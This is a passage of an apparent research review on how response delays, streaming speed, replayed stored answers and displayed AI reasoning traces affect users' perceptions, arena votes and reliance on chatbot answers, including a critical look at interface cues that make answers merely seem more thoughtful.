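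### Is nine seconds better than two?

The effect is small, with thoughtfulness ratings at 2 and 9 seconds differing by about a third of a standard deviation. Thoughtfulness was also one of seven quality ratings, and testing more ratings makes it likelier that one will differ by chance. If we correct for this by dividing the usual significance threshold by seven, thoughtfulness (*p* = 0.007) only just passes and usefulness (*p* = 0.028) does not. The thoughtfulness finding is therefore worth taking seriously, but the evidence for a special advantage at nine seconds is much weaker.

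A bigger worry is that the researchers excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those who otherwise qualified, because their typical wait overran its target by more than 20%. They chose a percentage because people perceive differences in time roughly in proportion to the length of the wait. But this allowed an overrun of 4 seconds in the twenty-second group and only 0.4 seconds in the two-second group. Since the software held every answer back until its target time, someone whose model typically took three seconds to start answering would have been excluded from the two-second group but kept in the others.

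One would therefore expect most of the 63 exclusions to have come from the two-second group, but the paper gives no breakdown. The remaining groups are almost exactly equal in size, so either the exclusions were spread more evenly than the rule suggests or more people started out in the two-second group. If that group did lose the people whose requests took longest to process, those who stayed may have differed from the other groups in what they asked, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the ratings. Repeating the analysis with everyone kept in the group they started in would be a useful check.

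The experiment is also easy to misreport because participants did not all see the same answers. Every group used GPT-4o, which wrote a new answer to whatever each person typed. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article from Tan's own engineering school, NYU Tandon, quotes Tan on how a short pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful and useful, which a reader could easily take to mean that the answers were identical.

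Another possible explanation is that people who faced long waits wrote better prompts and so got better answers. One participant in the twenty-second group said they included as much information as possible to avoid having to ask again. Tan and colleagues report no independent grading of the answers, so they can't rule this out. But it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Only 12 people mentioned changing how they prompted, and 7 of them were in the twenty-second group, which leaves at most 5 to account for the rise at nine seconds.

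NYU Tandon also warns that people may trust slower systems too much. The concern is reasonable, but rated trust did not rise with the wait in the experiment. However, trust was already around 6 out of 7, so it had little room to rise.

Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately pace their answers even when the model could respond faster. The delay would make answers seem a little more thoughtful without improving them, and it would take up users' time, whether or not it also deceived them. Participants sent between five and six prompts each, so waiting nine seconds instead of two for each answer added about 40 seconds to a 25-minute session. Someone who sends fifty prompts a day would lose nearly six minutes.

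Faster answers did better in other experiments. In *From Seconds to Sentiments*, Kim, Shams and Kim (2025) showed people recordings or screenshots of ChatGPT recommending places to travel. According to Lavnikevich's summary, people were more satisfied with recommendations that took 4 seconds than with ones that took 30, and found them more useful. In another of their studies, 2-second answers had an advantage over 8-second ones when they listed four destinations, but not when they listed thirty. This fits Efendić and colleagues' explanation for forecasts, that effort reassures people only if the task seems hard enough to need it.

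So the best wait depends on the task. Nine seconds may seem right for feedback on a career decision but far too long for a short list of cities.

### Filling the wait with words

Tan and colleagues deliberately left the screen nearly empty, but many products put something there during the wait. The simplest option is typing dots, borrowed from messaging apps, where they show that a person is typing. In a chatbot, they mainly show that the request has gone through and something is happening. That could have helped the participant who suspected a dead connection, although a pulsing cursor, which serves much the same purpose, had not been enough to reassure them.

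Text shown during the wait can do more than animated dots. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. Two groups saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the chatbot's advice appeared, and a third saw no pane. The pane's text described the chatbot's intentions and contained no reasoning about the problem. One group read that the chatbot would offer empathy and a safe, supportive setting, and the other read that it would offer expert guidance based on evidence and reliable knowledge.

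| | No pane | Emotional text | Expertise text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (out of 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Emotional responsiveness (out of 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (out of 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with no pane, the emotional text made the chatbot seem warmer and more emotionally responsive, and the expertise text raised the score for "understanding and trust". Differences in perceived competence were too small to be reliable, although the paper's introduction lists competence among the perceptions that the text shaped. The "understanding and trust" score combines one statement about trusting the chatbot with three about whether it understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so the score could rise without much change in trust.

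Cox and colleagues did not ask people to rate effort, but people brought it up anyway. One person who saw the expertise text felt the chatbot "was working for me to solve my problem". One who saw no pane thought it had "put minimal effort into its response". A few also linked the pane to acting on the advice, including one who felt more willing to follow it because of its professional tone. The researchers did not check whether anyone followed the advice.

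The group without a pane also had no five-second pause, so comparing it with the other groups mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the wait. The two groups that saw text waited equally long, so comparing them isolates the effect of the words better. The emotional text scored about ten points higher on emotional responsiveness, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The words evidently had an effect beyond that of the pause, but it is unclear how much of the other differences they explain.

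GPT-4o wrote the text in the pane and the advice in response to separate prompts, so the text did not describe how the advice was produced. The prompt for the advice was identical in all three groups, so the expertise group's advice had no more evidence behind it, despite the promise of evidence-based strategies in its pane. One participant in that group nevertheless took the pane as confirmation that the chatbot's information "was based on what it considered reliable sources".

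What a commercial chatbot displays may be more closely connected to what it computes, but the user can't judge this from the screen. A line such as "Checking the lease terms" could be a summary of text the model has just written, a stock phrase on a timer or, as in this experiment, a separate piece of writing about the chatbot's good intentions. Cox and colleagues point out that such a display may serve to communicate with the user and need not describe the processing literally.

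Earlier studies that they describe used even subtler cues. Göldi and Rietsche used a brain icon to signal that a chatbot was "thinking" and added statements of belief, such as "I believe that the user stated". Users then felt more strongly that the system had behaved as they expected, but because the icon and the statements were added together, it is unclear which had this effect. Schmidmaier and colleagues replaced the usual typing indicator in a mental health support chatbot with short "inner reflections" near the input box, such as "That makes me sad". This made the chatbot seem more empathetic, but a language model wrote the reflections, so they were not good evidence that the chatbot was sad.

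An impressive display can also disappoint users by raising their expectations. Several people in the experiment by Cox and colleagues said the pane had led them to expect more personal or more sophisticated advice than they got. One said that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Users of Buell and Norton's dating site were similarly disappointed, but a wrong answer that reads well may not disappoint users.

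Text shown during a wait can be useful even if it implies nothing about the quality of the answer. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which customers found a chatbot more transparent and reliable when it kept them informed about the waiting time and the status of their request. A designer can keep these messages accurate by tying them to events, so that "Searching the web" appears only when a search has begun. The tenant then learns that the connection works and that the answer will draw on a search, though not whether the search found the right law.

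### Wrong answers after a wait

Apart from Moon's, these experiments measured how people felt about a chatbot much more than what they did with its answers. In most of them, researchers could not have counted how often people accepted wrong answers, because a slogan or a kind reply to a friend isn't right or wrong in the way an answer about rent is. Rating a chatbot as more thoughtful might lead people to check its answers less, or it might have no effect on checking. An unchanged trust rating also doesn't prove that reliance stayed the same.

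Lavnikevich's master's thesis comes closest to measuring overreliance. In its two experiments, 36 people used a text chat and 34 used a voice version. Each person judged 100 prepared answers, half of them wrong but plausible. One wrong answer named Saturn, instead of Jupiter, as the planet with the shortest day. The answers came after 0.4 or 6 seconds. In the text version, typing dots appeared during the wait, and people had 13 seconds to decide whether they believed each answer.

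Lavnikevich predicted that people would believe quick answers more often when the question was simple and slow answers more often when it was complex. Results in the text experiment were in that direction, but in the voice experiment people tended to believe quick answers more often overall. The predicted pattern was not statistically significant in either experiment. Exploratory analyses suggested that the delay mattered more when people found it hard to judge whether an answer was correct, as the tenant does.

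People believed 64.7% of the answers in the text version and 68.2% in the voice version, although they knew that half were wrong. These figures combine right and wrong answers, but they set a minimum for overreliance. With equal numbers of each, the overall share believed is the average of *R* and *W*, the shares of right and wrong answers accepted:

*W* = 2 × (share believed) − *R*

*R* can't exceed 100%, so *W* was at least 29% in the text version and 36% in the voice version. The true figures were presumably higher, since people are unlikely to have believed every right answer.

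These experiments can't show that the wait is harmless. In the text version, people judged at most 900 wrong answers after each delay. By a rough calculation, that is enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points in *W*, but not one of two or three, which could matter in a product with millions of users. The setting was also unusual, because people knew that half the answers were wrong and had 13 seconds to decide. They may behave differently from someone who asks a chatbot about his own lease.

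A nine-second wait before every answer, or a message about expertise that appears every time, is the same for right and wrong answers. Designers therefore don't need an experiment to know that, by itself, it can at most act like cue A in the invented example. A uniform wait could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it changed what they do with the time.

Judging by the five in Tan's experiment, few people use the wait well without help. Tan and colleagues suggest that learning tools could use a pause to ask what the user would expect the answer to include. During the tenant's wait, the system might ask him to look up the relevant clause in his lease. None of these experiments tested whether such requests lead people to reject more wrong answers.

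## Showing an answer at once or as it is written

Designers can also choose whether to stream the answer, showing the words as the model writes them, or to show the whole answer at once. Streaming became the norm because people would otherwise stare at an empty screen until the answer was finished. But it also lets users see the model working. Buell and Norton's travel site displayed its work while users waited for the results, whereas in a streaming chatbot the work on display is the answer itself.

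Engineers have mostly asked whether text arrives fast enough. *Andes* (2024), a paper on running text-streaming services, divides the user's time into waiting for the first token and reading, and assumes that users gain nothing more once text arrives faster than they read. But data from a French website suggest that very fast text can lower people's opinion of an answer.

### A lottery between fresh and stored answers

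The website is compar:IA, a public service of the French government that Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one of them or declare a tie. The site names the models only afterwards. Sites like this, known as arenas, use the votes to rank models.

In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If someone had recently put the same opening prompt to the same model, the software chose at random whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The programmers meant replays to look like streaming, so they split the text into about fifteen pieces and added a pause of 0.2 seconds after each. A fault in the server cut these pauses short whenever the other model produced text. The typical replay therefore took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while the typical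 fresh answer took 4.3 seconds. Neither side showed anything until both answers had begun, so visitors often saw a complete answer next to one that was still being written.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this accident as an experiment. From the site's public logs they identified 11,699 answers that had been in the lottery, 65% of them replays. In the 474 decisive votes (those that picked a winner) between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won 22% of the time. The main estimate compares answers to the same prompt and adjusts for the week and the pair of models. It found that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 17 to 34).

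The arena's designers had expected the opposite. They wrote that faster responses "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable" (quoted by Chen and colleagues).

The 25.8-point penalty covers only conversations in which the visitor chose a winner. It falls to 15.9 points if a tie counts as half a win. Most conversations ended without a vote, so across all the answers in the lottery, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by only 1.5 points, from 11.2%, and raised its chance of losing by 2.3 points, from 11.0%.

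### The same words, shown twice

The software replayed a random selection of answers. Because a model rarely writes exactly the same thing twice, the comparison is between different texts that one model wrote for the same prompt. The texts were close in length, with replays 1.3% longer on average, and the selection did not depend on who was asking. The fresh texts could still have been better in some way that nobody measured.

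To rule this out, Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had been streamed to one visitor when new and later replayed to another, and had received decisive votes both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

This comparison holds the words fixed but is not randomised. A text had to appear fresh before it could be replayed, so the replay always came later, typically by about an hour, and was shown to different people. Only 44 of the texts had every appearance in the lottery. Among those, the gap was 28.2 points, with a wide margin of error. The lottery and the same-text comparison have different weaknesses but give nearly the same figure, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to differences in either the wording or the visitors.

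It is less clear how far the result extends. Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers in the lottery. Many prompts were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and others were exercises copied word for word. Schools and universities use the site a great deal, and a pupil who had just read the same paragraph on a neighbour's screen might well rate it lower as a stock answer. That would add to the penalty for a reason unrelated to speed. The tenant's question about his lease is much less likely to be in a store of recent answers.

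Voters could also attach labels to their choice. Relative to the answer beside it, voters were 23.2 points less likely to label a text "complete" when it was a replay, 12.2 points more likely to label it "superficial" and 7.0 points more likely to label it "incorrect". These differences are large, given that voters labelled only about 6% of answers "incorrect" overall. Voters chose these optional labels together with their vote, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Even so, they criticised the content of the same text more often when it appeared all at once.

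### Effort or easier reading

The labor illusion could explain the penalty, because a visitor who sees no work behind an answer may give it less credit. But text that appears all at once is also harder to follow than text that appears at a comfortable pace, and people may skim it. A replay changes both the visible work and the pace of the text, so it can't separate these two explanations.

Part of the penalty comes from the contrast between the two answers on the screen. When both were fresh, visitors gave 5.6% of individual answers a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. So people liked replays less even when neither answer was still growing, but the difference was about half as large. These results don't distinguish the effort explanation from the reading explanation, since both could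 apply with or without a second answer for comparison.

If the reading explanation is right, the penalty should be smaller for short answers, because one line is easy to read at any speed. As predicted, the penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. But the figure for short answers is very imprecise, and Chen and colleagues found no reliable steady trend with length.

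Laboratory work on text speed gives the reading explanation some support. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine they were writing a story for young adults or material for a tourist agency. When participants clicked a button, an AI continuation appeared in one of five styles. The researchers had prepared all the texts and paired them with the styles at random. At the fastest speed, a short sentence appears in less than a tenth of a second, which is close to showing the text at once. The ratings below run from −2 to 2.

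| | 160 words a minute | 600 words a minute | 6,000 words a minute | Backwards | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Like a human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

People rated the text highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most adults read, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the display style would not affect perceived quality. People also found this speed the most comfortable, and many said they read along as the words appeared. Trust did not differ reliably among the three forward speeds.

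Some comments fit the effort explanation better. One participant wrote that slow text "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the answer seem accurate. Others found slow text more detailed and fast text lacking in depth, although the speed was unrelated to the content. One person thought the backwards and random text looked like an error, another case of odd timing suggesting a fault.

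The effect on quality ratings was small, with a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation between 600 and 6,000 words a minute. By a rough calculation, that would give the slower text about 55% of the votes head to head, whereas fresh answers on compar:IA won 78% against replays. The arena may magnify the effect because visitors see both deliveries side by side, often for answers with similar content. Zhou's participants also judged text for an imaginary assignment, and their ratings had no consequences.

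Jin and Gong (2026) compared text that appeared word by word with text that appeared line by line. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people accepted the word-by-word version more readily because they felt more immersed, but less so when they needed to understand the content. Accepting text is closer to relying on it than rating its quality is. The result is also a little worrying, because people can feel immersed in a text without reading it carefully.

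Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could show why streaming helps. All participants would see the same answer appear at the same pace, and half would learn that software sets this pace regardless of how much work the model did. Learning this should reduce the benefit of streaming if people had been giving the model credit for effort, but it should make no difference if streaming just makes text easier to read.

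Votes can't measure overreliance, because they record which answer a visitor preferred but not whether either answer was right or whether the visitor acted on it. If streaming earns an answer credit for effort, it would act like cue A and raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. If it helps people read closely, they might catch more errors and could become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Visitors used the label "incorrect" more often on replays, but unless we know which answers were wrong, we can't tell whether instant display made them usefully sceptical or just unfair. An arena could find out by including questions with known answers.

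### Slow answers on busy days

The replay lottery shows what happens when readers can't watch an answer being written. Comparing fast answers with slow ones isn't enough to show whether a longer wait helps or harms a streamed answer, because long answers take longer to write, hard questions tend to get long answers, and reasoning models are both slow and capable.

Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much slower or faster each answer was than usual for the same model in the same month, given the length of the answer and of any reasoning. Some kinds of text might still take longer for reasons connected with their quality. To get round this, they used the fact that everyone given a model waited longer when its provider was busy. For each visitor, they looked at how slow the same model had been that day for other people.

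A visitor's question can't affect how long other people wait, so if visitors behave differently on days when a model is slow for everyone else, the wait is the likely cause. Statisticians call such an outside source of variation an instrument. It works only if slow days don't bring different people or questions, and if congestion affects visitors only by making them wait.

Visitors and their prompts looked much the same on busy days as on other days. The other condition is less certain, because models wrote somewhat less reasoning on busy days and an overloaded server can slow the whole page. Congestion also typically changed waits by only about 10%, so the estimates for a doubled wait extrapolate far beyond the usual variation in the data.

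The analysis covers 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh. An answer typically took 20 seconds from request to last word. Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win the vote. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. An answer with twice as much text was nearly 10 points more likely to win.

Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. After their first exchange, 23.1% asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that figure by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate from congestion alone is similar but only just distinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The follow-up rate hardly changed across the rest, where typical waits ranged from about 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where visitors typically waited almost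 two minutes, the rate was 3.6 points lower. The tenant's twenty-second wait would probably make little difference to whether they asked another question.

Because people on a comparison site know that they are testing models, Chen and colleagues studied ordinary use with WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the transcripts. They analysed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025, comparing models in use during the same hour. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. When a reply took nearly three times as long as usual, this share fell by 1.3 percentage points in the direct comparison and 1.8 percentage points in the comparison based on congestion.

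Users were less likely to keep asking questions after slower replies on both compar:IA and WildChat, but the WildChat evidence is uneven. In the congestion estimates, the effect is clear for the old GPT-3.5 models but undetectable for the GPT-4 family and o1. Most of the drop on WildChat came between the fastest replies and the next fastest, whereas on compar:IA it came among the slowest. WildChat's replies typically took only six seconds, so users there may have been less patient. Someone who stops asking isn't necessarily dissatisfied, since the reply may have answered the question.

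### The first word, the pace and the last word

In a laboratory experiment, Tan and colleagues found that answers seemed more thoughtful after a longer wait. The apparent conflict with the findings above arises mostly because the studies changed different parts of how answers were delivered.

| | Wait before the first word | How the text appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | At one fixed pace | Answers seemed less thoughtful after 2 seconds |
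| Zhou and colleagues | Not varied | At three speeds, backwards or in random order | Quality ratings were highest at 600 words a minute |
| Chen and colleagues, replays | The same for both answers on a screen | All at once or streamed | Replays lost votes |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Longer on busy days, but not measured separately | Streamed | No detectable gain in votes, fewer follow-up questions |

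compar:IA showed neither answer until both had begun, so visitors waited equally long for the first word of each. The replay's loss therefore does not show whether a pause before the answer is good or bad. Congestion could have lengthened the initial pause, the time spent writing, or both, but the logs record only the total.

The studies also covered different ranges of waiting times. The typical answer on compar:IA took 20 seconds to finish, and Tan found no further gain beyond nine seconds, so most of the congestion data may come from waits too long for extra time to help. Tan's participants also rated one assistant by itself, while visitors to compar:IA chose between two answers and may have paid more attention to the text.

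None of these studies varied the initial pause and the pace of the text independently, though this would not be hard to do. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a research tool that reveals a reply at 20 milliseconds per character. With streaming, the first characters typically appeared within about 0.5 to 2 seconds, but the whole reply took 12.5 to 16 seconds, mostly because of the animation. The pace a user sees can therefore be a programmer's setting that has little to do with the model's speed.

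### Storing answers without making them look worse

Stored answers save computation and time, so any company that gets many repeated questions has reason to use them. The compar:IA data show that stored answers can also make a model look worse than it is. The obvious remedy is to replay the stored text more slowly.

The site's programmers repaired the fault in October 2026, but the intended pauses may be too short. An answer shown in fifteen pieces, 0.2 seconds apart, takes about three seconds whatever its length. For a text of 1,500 characters, that is about 5,000 words a minute, close to the fastest speed in Zhou's experiment. At 600 words a minute, the same text would take 25 seconds. Choosing one pace for everybody is also difficult. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025), readers adjusted the speed of the text to suit themselves, and their preferences varied a good deal. Zhou and colleagues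 suggest letting users set the pace, as some video games do.

A slow replay would also imply that the model is still writing when it finished an hour ago. If streaming helps people read, this may be harmless, and the designer could label the answer as saved without losing the benefit. But if people think better of an answer because it seems to take effort, they are giving credit for work that isn't happening. Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether a slower display helps users or only improves their opinion of the answer, and they advise against adding delays to make answers seem thoughtful.

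### What a leaderboard counts

Arenas turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *R* and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between them. On the commonly used Elo scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

A penalty of 25.8 percentage points turns an even contest into a 24% chance of winning, equivalent to a gap of about 200 Elo points. If an arena replayed a tenth of one model's answers and none of its rivals', the model's average chance of winning would fall by 2.6 percentage points, which would lower its rating by about 18 Elo points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports a gap of 19 points between first and second place on another leaderboard built on votes.

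The real damage on compar:IA was probably much smaller. All models were subject to the lottery, although the ones visitors chose most often would have had more stored answers to replay. The 474 contests between a replay and a fresh answer are also few compared with the 137,293 decisive French-language votes in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the same arena. Termignon and colleagues call their rankings "indicative rather than definitive".

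Arenas already adjust for some features of presentation. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the best-known arena, corrected its scores for the length of answers and the number of headers and lists, but not for delivery. Scale AI went further and adjusted for loading time. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and it suggested that they might associate the wait with deeper thought. After an adjustment for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking dropped from second place to seventh. (With length and formatting included as well, it came third.)

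Adjusting for response time could easily go too far. Scale AI observed which answers happened to be slow and acknowledges that something other than the delay might explain why people preferred them. The congestion data suggest this is the case, because delays unrelated to the question did not detectably make people favor an answer. If slow answers win because the model used the time to reason better, adjusting for time would underrate the model.

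Showing every answer in the same way is safer than correcting the scores afterwards. Scale AI's *voice showdown* starts both spoken answers at the same moment. In compar:IA, both answers also started together, but one finished almost at once, so a simultaneous start is not enough to make the delivery equal. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares code suggestions, shows neither until both are complete. This removes any difference in delivery, but programmers became less likely to accept either suggestion as the slower model took longer.

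A vote between two answers can't measure that kind of drawback, because a delay that affects both answers doesn't change which one wins. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how often users ask a follow-up question.

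## Showing the model's reasoning

A designer can hide a model's reasoning trace, summarize it or show it in full. Unlike a fixed delay or a typing animation, a trace varies with the question and contains statements that users can check against what they know, so it could help them catch mistakes. But it could also just impress them with how much work the model seems to have done.

### What the main products show

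OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. ChatGPT typically puts this in a drop-down panel that users can open, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Too Much?* According to Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) in *ReTrace*, DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few reasoning models that show their complete trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also show theirs.

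Anthropic has gradually reduced how much of Claude's reasoning it sends to developers by default. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of its thinking text, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves the text out unless the developer asks for a summary. These settings apply to products that other companies build on Claude, not to Anthropic's own chat app. If the tenant uses a housing charity's chatbot built on a recent Claude model, he may see no reasoning because nobody changed the default.

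It is unclear how many people read a model's reasoning when it is available. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants said they reviewed the reasoning sometimes or often, but the researchers had deliberately recruited people who knew reasoning models well. Most experiments put the reasoning where participants could hardly miss it, so their results apply mainly to users who open the reasoning panel.

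### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Suppose the landlord has already told the tenant that a friend wants to move into the flat. The chatbot doesn't know this, so its answer about the remaining rent may be wrong, and only the tenant could notice.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested a similar situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people act as hiring managers, who studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants saw ratings for education and experience, which the AI also had. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate in person, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Personality fit carried the most weight in the formula for the right decision, so people who used it well could do better than the AI.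 Participants judged each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, with one line of argument, and a third saw an extensive version, with three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
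|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, when the person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once the person knew more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. Seeing the reasoning also reduced how much they gained from having that fact themselves. The length of the reasoning did not reliably affect agreement, although research on persuasion suggests that more arguments persuade more.

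The group without reasoning saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", so every group had a sign that the AI was working. The extra agreement therefore seems to come from the reasoning itself. Longer viewing time is an unlikely explanation, because the extensive reasoning took longer to stream than the brief reasoning but produced almost the same agreement.

The effect was modest, since a rise of four points is less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. The smaller gain in accuracy is also a little ambiguous, because it is measured from the first 20 candidates, where people who saw reasoning did slightly better. Some of the three-point difference may therefore come from having less room to improve, and some from neglecting the new information. Chen, Gao and Liang report overall agreement, which doesn't show how much of the increase came from accepting wrong recommendations. But people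 with all three ratings could have outperformed the AI, so agreeing with it more often was probably a mistake on average.

### Summaries and full traces on logic problems

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people an AI assistant and ten logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose problems on which their two AI models gave the same answers, five right and five wrong. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 5.

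| | Answer only | Summary with the answer | Full trace before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The researchers had predicted that seeing either kind of reasoning would help people solve more problems. Summaries did not change scores, but they raised trust. The evidence is good because GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups and each group had almost 190 people. By a rough calculation, the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.25 problems out of ten.

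The result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models were equally accurate on these problems, but one may have written more confusing or persuasive text, which might explain the full-trace group's lower scores. People in that group also had to press a button to see the answer after the reasoning, while those in the summary group saw both together. The button was meant to encourage people to think for themselves first, so it probably didn't cause the lower scores.

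Participants' accounts suggest why traces didn't help more. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the AI as their main source of answers, and one said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". In the summary group, 28% relied mainly on the AI. Only 21% of the full-trace group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning, versus 29% of the summary group. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them.

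All three groups greatly overestimated their scores. People who found the assistant more interesting and exciting to use tended to overestimate more, and once the analysis accounted for this, trust no longer reliably predicted overestimation. The researchers suggest that people mistake an enjoyable, fluent exchange for evidence that they are doing well. This is a correlation, so it's also possible that people who thought they were doing well enjoyed themselves more.

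The scores don't distinguish between accepting the AI's wrong answers and rejecting its right ones.

### Do traces persuade or inform?

Palod and colleagues did separate the two. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem, roughly the tenant's position with tenancy law. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

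Each person saw the answers in one of five ways: alone, with the full trace, with a summary of the trace, or with one of two kinds of explanation that another model wrote afterwards. One kind defended the answer, and the other gave arguments for and against it. The last two columns below are calculated from the published acceptance rates using the measures defined earlier for the invented example.

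| | Right answers accepted (*R*) | Wrong answers accepted (*W*) | Discrimination | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 0.39 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so their discrimination between right and wrong answers rose from 6 points to 21. That is as high as with arguments on both sides, which the abstract calls the only format that genuinely improved discrimination. The abstract also says that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct,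 but the study's figures don't support this for traces.

Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the results. People with traces called more answers correct, 64.5% compared with 57.3%, although only half were correct. The statistic *c*, which is lower when people accept answers more readily, fell from −0.18 to −0.39. In this sample, traces made people both readier to accept answers and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues emphasise the greater readiness to accept. They also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

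The experiment is too small to show that traces inform people, but it also gives no good reason to conclude that they don't. With about 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, every figure for *W* rests on about 100 judgments. Even if these judgments were independent, the 15-point rise in discrimination would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The rise in *R* alone just exceeds its margin of about 13 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar and the researchers compared several formats.

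Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They called the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases. The published percentages imply that in those cases they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. A trace that doesn't seem to make sense may therefore be a useful warning, but seeming to make sense may be a poor reason to believe the answer. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

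### Giving both sides

Participants in the experiment accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time, when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues compare this format to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding whether to publish it. A model can produce an objection to any answer, including a right one, so readers have to judge whether the objection is good rather than treat its existence as evidence that the answer is wrong.

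Two-sided arguments seem to have affected people differently from a trace. People's readiness to accept answers barely changed (*c* = −0.19), but they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Like cue B in the earlier example, two-sided arguments raised *R* and lowered *W*. Summaries also did both, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues say that no other format did.

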